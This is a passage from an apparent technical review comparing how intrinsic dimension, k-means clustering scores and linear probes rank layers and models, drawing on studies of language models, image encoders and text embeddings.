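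The probes' sudden jump in accuracy between layers 1 and 2 is harder to explain. Every "elbowed his way" sentence has "way" as its object, so a probe on the object should identify that pattern at any layer. Even if it guessed among the other three patterns, its accuracy would be 50%, so the chance-level score at layer 1 may be an error. The later scores also need a control for surface words, because the researchers found their sentences by searching for particular sequences of word types.

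### Intrinsic dimension over depth

Intrinsic dimension can be estimated without labels, so it would be an easy way to choose a layer for a probe if its peak or trough reliably matched the best one. Findings differ on whether the peak or the trough is the better guide.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied image-GPT and ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. They found the most informative layers at a trough in the estimated dimension of the representations. In ESM-2, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, depending on the model's size, then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for most of the remaining layers. In the larger versions of image-GPT, it fell to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network, then rose to a second, lower peak.

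Their labels were image categories and protein superfamilies, which are groups of distantly related proteins. Neighbourhood overlap with these labels was highest in the trough after the first peak in dimension. Valeriani and colleagues therefore recommend using the trough to choose a layer when labels are scarce. This doesn't directly show where a linear probe would work best, but Doimo notes that the developers of image-GPT also found linear probes most accurate in the middle layers, so the trough seems to suit both measures for that network.

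Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, instead linked useful information to a peak in intrinsic dimension. They estimated the dimension from the last tokens of short passages, 10,000 at a time, in five language models with 32 layers each. It was high from about layer 7 to layer 20 in most of the models, but from layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT-6.7B. Shuffling the words greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none, which suggests that the peak reflects something the models learned about language.

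Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect whether film reviews were positive and whether comments were toxic. Accuracy levelled off during the high-dimensional phase and stayed high afterwards. Small neural probes for word order and coherence showed a similar pattern, while information about sentence length faded. The peak in dimension therefore matches the point where probe accuracy levels off, not a single best layer.

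This match is loose in most of the models, because the phase covers more than a third of the network. OPT-6.7B is a better test. The phase begins about ten layers later in OPT-6.7B than in the other models, and its probes also level off later.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Valeriani and colleagues partly because the methods differ. The earlier study averaged all token vectors and used nearest neighbours, while theirs used the last token and trained classifiers. High dimension can especially harm neighbour-based scores. At layer 34 of ResNet152, where the dimension peaks, Doimo found that one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. An image that appears in so many lists lowers the overlap for every category except its own. A linear probe doesn't use neighbours, so it can still do well at such a layer.

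The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. If probes stay accurate after the peak, a researcher could choose the trough that follows, which is a good layer for neighbour-based scores, and lose little probe accuracy.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) compared intrinsic dimension with the answers that 28 language models gave to multiple-choice questions. The label was the letter of the correct option. On MMLU questions, accuracy rose most sharply just after intrinsic dimension peaked.

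However, Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy by applying the model's own output matrix, which normally converts the last layer's vector into scores for the next word, to every earlier layer instead of training a probe. Low accuracy at an early layer may mean only that the answer is in a form this matrix can't decode, and a trained probe might find it at an earlier layer. The clearest peaks in dimension were also in what each layer's multi-layer perceptron adds to the running vector, while accuracy was measured on the running vector itself. On arithmetic problems, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise after a low point in the dimension instead of a peak. Joshi and colleagues accordingly treat the link between dimension and accuracy as a correlation, and it doesn't show which layer is best for a probe.

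Results for grammatical labels give some support to the trough. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) estimated intrinsic dimension separately for eight parts of speech. In two bidirectional models, classifiers fitted to the average embedding of each part of speech did better at layers with lower intrinsic dimension. The association was strongest for determiners, pronouns and prepositions.

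Their results also show that the dimension peaks at different layers for different types of word. In Llama-3.2-3B, it peaked at layer 4 for prepositions and at layers 9 and 19 for determiners and pronouns, and all the word types shared a peak at layer 15. Proper nouns, the type closest to entity names, kept relatively stable neighbours throughout the models. A profile based on whole passages may therefore be a poor guide to the best layer for entity mentions.

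Measures of spread can also seem to conflict because they compare different sets of tokens. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including text classification and clustering. Middle layers usually did better than the last, by 2% to 16% on average. In Pythia-410M, token vectors were least spread out in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues describe as compression. Yet Cheng and colleagues found high intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of Pythia models. These findings can both be right, because Skean and colleagues compared tokens within one text, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts.

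Middle layers don't have an advantage in every kind of network. In four of the five image transformers that Skean and colleagues tested, probe accuracy for image categories rose through to the last layers. The exception was trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers conclude that the training task matters more than whether the data are text or images, although a single exception is weak evidence.

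Even within one layer, a low intrinsic dimension doesn't show that the network separates a category well. Doimo estimated the intrinsic dimension of 895 image categories at the output of ResNet152. The values ranged from 13 to 29 but had almost no relation to how accurately the network classified each category.

### Choosing a layer on a plateau

Testing every layer of one network keeps the inputs, labels and training fixed, so it can show the order in which different kinds of structure appear. The order is clear in ResNet152, where neighbourhood overlap rises before ARI and the gap between them is large and spans several layers. The exact layer at which each kind of structure starts is less certain, because it depends on the score threshold the researcher chooses.

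Correlations between two measures across layers are weaker evidence because neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so 24 layers don't provide 24 independent observations. Two measures that both rise smoothly with depth will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. This shared trend could partly explain the correlations that Skean and colleagues report between label-free measures and task scores. A better check is whether a relationship holds when the peak moves to another depth, as it does in OPT-6.7B.

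The "best layer" is often one of many that are almost equally good. In Aiersilan's study, the best linear probe for Qwen on HaluEval was at block 19, with an AUC of 0.997, and the best small neural probe was at block 25, with 0.998. The six-block difference has no practical meaning. On the synthetic statements, several late blocks reached 1.000, and Aiersilan acknowledges that the choice among them is arbitrary. Those scores may be too high because the 400 statements come from only 78 facts, so the same fact must appear in both the training and test sets.

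Sampling error makes the choice of block even less certain. Each test set in that study had about 80 items, so an AUC of 0.91 on a single test set has a standard error of about 0.03. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block for each model would lower the AUC by at most 0.02. Differences between blocks are somewhat more reliable than the individual scores, because all the blocks are tested on the same items, but a gap of 0.01 is still weak evidence that one block is better.

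Choosing the layer with the highest score also overstates how good that layer is. If ten layers were equally good and had independent errors of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.05 too high on average. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes this bias, as Brzezinka did for familiar and invented names.

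Researchers should report the full range of layers whose scores are close to the best, because the distance between two peaks can be misleading. For Llama, the best probe and the highest separation ratio were 17 blocks apart on both HaluEval (15 and 32) and FEVER (17 and 0). On HaluEval, the probe's accuracy falls only slightly by the last block, so choosing a block by separation ratio would lose little accuracy. On FEVER, the same method would select block 0, where the model hasn't yet processed the claim.

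## Comparisons between models

Unlike two layers of one network, two models can differ in architecture, training data and embedding length all at once. It is therefore easier to find that two measures rank the models differently than to explain why. The labels in this section are emotions, image categories and sources of text, not entities.

### Emotions in seven language models

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 36,308 Reddit comments. Each comment had one of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). The researchers asked each model to identify the emotion and took the embedding at the last position of the prompt. At every layer, they ran k-means with 28 clusters and calculated AMI. They then trained linear probes at the layer where AMI was highest.

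Peak AMI was only 0.171 to 0.213, while the probes reached a macro F1 of 0.360 to 0.404. The two scores use different scales, so we can't conclude from the gap alone that clustering did worse. The content of the clusters is better evidence. When the researchers varied the number of clusters from 2 to 35, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters in every model, and those two largely separated positive comments from negative ones.

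With 28 clusters, two comments with the same label shared a cluster 14% to 18% of the time on average. Two comments with different emotions from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared one 5% to 6% of the time, and two with emotions from different families about 3% of the time. K-means therefore found broad groups of emotions but captured the individual labels only weakly. The probes recovered the individual labels better, but with a macro F1 of 0.4, the labels were still far from linearly separable.

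The table compares the models on four scores. The first is the AMI between the two-cluster grouping and the positive and negative labels. The last measures how well the models named the emotion themselves when given the list of labels.

| Model | AMI, positive or negative | Probe F1, 4 sentiment classes | Probe F1, 28 labels | Own answers, F1, 28 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.263 | 0.632 | 0.376 | 0.055 |
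| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.638 | 0.404 | 0.225 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.263 | 0.642 | 0.378 | 0.242 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.313 | 0.629 | 0.368 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.289 | 0.625 | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.352 | 0.623 | 0.365 | 0.245 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.401 | 0.289 |

Qwen2.5-3B has the highest AMI and the lowest four-class probe score. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.36, but with so few models, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. The labels also differ slightly, because the AMI excludes neutral and ambiguous comments and the probe includes them.

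For the full set of 28 labels, the paper reports that peak AMI rose from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B and again to Llama-3.1-8B, fell from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, and hardly changed between the two Qwen models. Probe F1 also rose from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B and fell in Gemma. However, it fell from 0.404 to 0.378 between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, where AMI rose, and it rose in Qwen, where AMI stayed level.

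The reversal in Llama is weak evidence that the two measures disagree. Macro F1 gives every label equal weight, and the test set had only about six comments labelled "grief" and eight labelled "pride". Recognising one more comment about grief would raise macro F1 by a little under 0.01, so a few comments could account for the whole drop of 0.026. Choosing the layer by clustering score adds more doubt, because it may reduce probe accuracy more in some models than in others.

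How the researchers extracted the embedding affected AMI more than which model they used. In Llama-3.2-1B, averaging the vectors of the comment's own tokens cut the best AMI from 0.171 to 0.045, and leaving out the request to identify the emotion cut it to 0.106. The best and worst of the seven models differed by only 0.042. The researchers chose their method by testing it only on Llama-3.2-1B, so it may suit some models better than others.

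Neither measure predicted the models' own answers well. Gemma-2-9B came second at naming the emotion but last on the 28-label probe. Answers also depend on whether a model keeps to the permitted labels. About 17.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers matched none of them, compared with 1.5% of Gemma-2-9B's.

### A clearer reversal in image encoders

In *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022) compared six self-supervised image encoders, networks that learn from images without category labels. All six use the ResNet-50 architecture, so differences in their scores come from their training.

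MoCo and SimCLR learn to give two altered copies of one image similar embeddings and to push the embeddings of different images apart. SimSiam matches the copies without comparing different images, and Barlow Twins also penalizes coordinates that duplicate one another. DeepCluster and SwAV sort images into clusters during training and learn to predict the clusters.

The researchers froze each encoder and scored it in three ways. They trained a linear probe, classified each test image by the labels of its nearest training images, and ran k-means with as many clusters as categories. For k-means, they paired each cluster with one category, choosing the pairing that got the most images right. The resulting accuracy can't exceed either purity or best-match inverse purity, because purity lets several clusters match the same category and inverse purity lets several categories match the same cluster.

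The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as percentages. Ranks among the six self-supervised encoders are in brackets.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster | 75.19 (1) | 63.70 (1) | 31.79 (3) |
| SwAV | 74.87 (2) | 61.14 (3) | 28.69 (5) |
| Barlow Twins | 71.78 (3) | 62.90 (2) | 34.88 (2) |
| MoCo | 69.95 (4) | 58.59 (4) | 38.30 (1) |
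| SimCLR | 68.95 (5) | 54.57 (5) | 29.78 (4) |
| SimSiam | 67.89 (6) | 53.66 (6) | 26.20 (6) |
| Trained with labels | 76.04 | 73.41 | 58.92 |

MoCo ranks first by k-means but fourth by both other measures, while SwAV ranks second by linear probe and fifth by k-means. MoCo beats SwAV by 9.6 points on k-means and trails it by 4.9 on the linear probe. These gaps are too large to come from the choice of test images, since with 50,000 images each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Unequal training time can't explain the reversal either, because both encoders trained for 800 rounds. Shorter training may partly explain why SimSiam ranks last, since it trained for only 100 rounds.

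Gwilliam and Shrivastava also tested six datasets with fine-grained categories, such as bird species and car models. The next table gives rank correlations between the measures across the six self-supervised encoders, calculated from the published scores.

| Collection | Categories | Linear probe and nearest neighbours | Linear probe and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
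| Aircraft | 100 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Dogs | 120 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Birds (NABirds) | 555 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Birds (Caltech) | 200 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Each correlation is based on only six encoders, but nearest neighbours ranked them much as the linear probe did on every collection. Agreement with k-means ranged from strong to nonexistent across collections. The k-means correlation for cars means little, because k-means accuracy was between 8% and 9% for all six encoders and their order could be due to chance.

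One likely reason is that the nearest-neighbour classifier, like the probe, learns from labelled training images. Like neighbourhood overlap, it can give a high score even when a category, such as a bird species, is split into several groups. K-means with one cluster per category gives such a split a low score.

The linear probe and k-means can disagree widely about the encoder trained with labels. On ImageNet, it beats DeepCluster by less than one point on the linear probe but by 27 points on k-means. On aircraft and cars, it scores about 10 points below the best self-supervised encoder on the linear probe but ranks first on k-means.

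### Agreement between nearest neighbours and probes

A more recent study of satellite images supports the finding that nearest neighbours and linear probes usually agree. In *Less Is More*, Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small, carefully chosen set of images could replace a large archive for self-supervised training. They trained a network from scratch on each set and scored it on five classification tasks. The networks in each comparison have the same architecture and training method and differ only in their training images, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most.

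The study used two training methods, DINOv2 and LeJEPA, and three ways of choosing 10% of the archive. One keeps the most built-up places, another, SemDeDup, discards near-duplicates, and the study's own method, GeoSelect, also favours images with varied content. With DINOv2, both measures ranked GeoSelect first, built-up places second, SemDeDup third and the full archive last. With LeJEPA, only the middle two swapped.

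The measures disagreed more on a second archive, which covers the United States. The table gives average scores over the five tasks, with ranks in brackets.

| Training images | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive | 61.9 (5) | 69.0 (3) |
| Random 1% | 62.1 (4) | 68.8 (5) |
| Most built-up 1% | 63.1 (2) | 69.1 (2) |
| SemDeDup 1% | 62.5 (3) | 69.4 (1) |
| GeoSelect 1% | 63.3 (1) | 68.9 (4) |

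GeoSelect ranks first by nearest neighbours and fourth by linear probe, but all five probe scores are within 0.6 points of one another. Astruc and colleagues had the resources for only a few training runs and advise caution about small differences. The linear probe result is therefore closer to a tie than a reversal, and the two measures mostly agree in this study. Astruc and colleagues did not test k-means, the measure that disagreed most in Gwilliam and Shrivastava's work.

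### Following one network and comparing several

A measure can track one network's progress closely and still be poor at identifying the best of several networks. *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg, 2022) compared several scores with linear probe accuracy, using copies of an image network saved every 20 rounds of training. The study covered three training methods (SimSiam, SimCLR and MoCo-v2) and two image collections, with 10 and 100 categories.

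Before clustering, they reduced each embedding from 512 numbers to three with UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep close neighbours together. They then ran k-means and measured AMI with the true categories. During training, AMI's correlation with probe accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.98 in every case. These correlations show that clusters and probes improved together, but a shared upward trend alone would produce high correlations.

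The silhouette of the same clusters was an unreliable guide to probe accuracy, with correlations from −0.85 to 0.59 depending on the training method, the collection and whether the untrained network was included. The silhouette of the true categories worked better for SimSiam and SimCLR, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.97, but not for MoCo-v2. These silhouettes stayed within 0.05 of zero even though the categories became easier to separate.

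Xu and colleagues then compared 17 finished networks from three architecture families. Within a family, the correlation between AMI and probe accuracy was 0.69 to 0.92. When they pooled the families, the correlation fell to 0.20 on one collection and 0.38 on the other. This can happen if AMI rises with probe accuracy in each family but one family has higher AMI than the others at the same accuracy.

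The pooled figures are uncertain, because a correlation of 0.38 among 17 networks is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.7. Even so, they don't support using AMI to choose between architectures.

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) judged the silhouette more favourably in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. They clustered 26 image collections using several encoders and found that the silhouette correlated strongly with AMI, especially when they calculated it after UMAP. They recommend it as a substitute for AMI when no labels are available.

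Two differences between the studies help explain their conflicting results. Xu and colleagues formed clusters in the three-dimensional UMAP space but calculated the silhouette in the original 512 dimensions, where the same clusters may look poorly separated. Lowe and colleagues pooled results across collections, and both silhouette and AMI tend to be higher for easy collections than for hard ones, whichever encoder is used. The correlation could therefore be strong even if the silhouette did not help choose the best encoder for a particular collection.

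### Purity and usefulness in text embeddings

Purity has a mixed record as a guide to which text embeddings are useful. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of embedding for choosing a language model's training text. Three came from existing models: BERT, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and Gecko, which Google built for search. The other two came from a small language model the researchers trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. They made one by averaging the model's starting vectors for all tokens in a passage, and the other by averaging its final-layer vectors.

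All embeddings were reduced to 64 dimensions and grouped with a version of k-means that keeps clusters similar in size, which makes the purity scores easier to compare. The labels were the Pile's sources, such as Wikipedia and collections of computer code.

The researchers also measured whether passages in the same cluster were about equally hard for a language model to predict. Finally, they used each embedding to choose a varied fifth of the Pile, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on that subset, and averaged the model's scores on 23 language tasks.

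| Embedding | Purity by source | Similar difficulty within clusters | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, final layer | Top two | Top two | 53.83 |
| Small model, starting vectors | Top two | Top two | 53.13 |
| Gecko | Third | Poor | 53.30 |
| BERT | Bottom two | Below the small model | 53.07 |
| USE | Bottom two | Below the small model | 52.85 |
| Random selection | – | – | 51.92 |

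Gecko's clusters were fairly pure, but the passages in them varied widely in difficulty. Sam and colleagues conclude that purity alone can't explain how well an embedding groups passages of similar difficulty. The three embeddings with the purest clusters also gave the three best task scores, so Gecko's result doesn't show that purity fails to predict usefulness in general. But that agreement is weak, because all five embeddings scored within one point of one another and starting vectors beat BERT by only 0.06 points.

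Text embedding benchmarks such as MTEB also need careful interpretation, because they combine retrieval, clustering, classification and ranking tasks. Sam and colleagues observe that recent work has focused on improving the combined score. Two models with equal combined scores could rank in opposite orders on clustering and classification, so the separate scores are more useful for choosing a model for either task.

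### Possible causes of the reversals

**Training objective.** Lowe and colleagues tested the effect of training with labels by taking self-supervised encoders, training them further to predict ImageNet categories, and clustering the same collections again. On average, AMI rose by 11.1 percentage points for collections similar to ImageNet but fell by 5.8 points for very different images, such as faces, tumour tissue and satellite photographs. These averages exclude MAE, an encoder that clusters poorly without this training.

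The encoders were the same before the extra training, so this is good evidence that learning from labels rearranges embeddings into clusters that match those labels. It also helps explain why the label-trained encoder scores so much higher under k-means on ImageNet. The experiment measured only clustering, so it doesn't show how much linear probe results would have changed.

The reversal between MoCo and SwAV is harder to explain. SwAV comes fifth on k-means even though it learns by sorting images into clusters, possibly because the clusters form in a later part of the network. SwAV and DeepCluster each have an extra output stage that assigns images to 3,000 clusters, and those assignments were about 11 points more accurate than 3,000 k-means clusters of the embeddings.

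Other training settings could matter as much as the objective. Gwilliam and Shrivastava found that SwAV's embeddings were more similar to those of DeepCluster trained with the same batch size and image cropping than to those of SwAV trained with smaller batches. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time to see which makes MoCo rank first by k-means.

Gwilliam and Shrivastava include batch normalisation in their linear probes, so every coordinate has a similar spread before the classifier uses it. They describe no such step for k-means. They suggest that normalisation may explain why their probes favoured self-supervised encoders more than an earlier study's classifiers did, but they didn't test this by removing it. Unequal spread can make k-means and linear probes disagree, but it is a further conjecture that it explains the k-means results here. Rescaling the coordinates before running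 k-means would be an easy test.

In the emotion study, the researchers scaled every embedding to the same length. This doesn't equalise how much the embeddings vary along different directions, so the difference between positive and negative feeling could still dominate the distances between them.

**Label granularity.** Lowe and colleagues also scored clusters of 100,000 photographs of plants and animals against labels at seven levels, from kingdom to species. The score was the share of uncertainty about the label that the clusters removed, corrected for chance. It was high for kingdom, phylum and class, but at most 10% for species. Clustering scores therefore fall when the labels are finer, even on the same images.

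Finer labels also make linear probes less accurate, so granularity causes a reversal only if it affects the two measures unequally. DeepCluster's results suggest that it might. Its probe accuracy falls from 94% on flowers to 68% on cars, while its k-means accuracy falls from 60% to 9%. This is only suggestive, because the two collections differ in many ways besides granularity.

K-means may also find a sensible grouping that the labels don't describe. When Lowe and colleagues clustered photographs of house numbers, the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font of the digits more than the digit in the centre, which was the label. They noticed this by looking at the images and didn't measure it.

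Entity labels are finer than most of the labels in these studies, so clustering may understate how well a model distinguishes entities.
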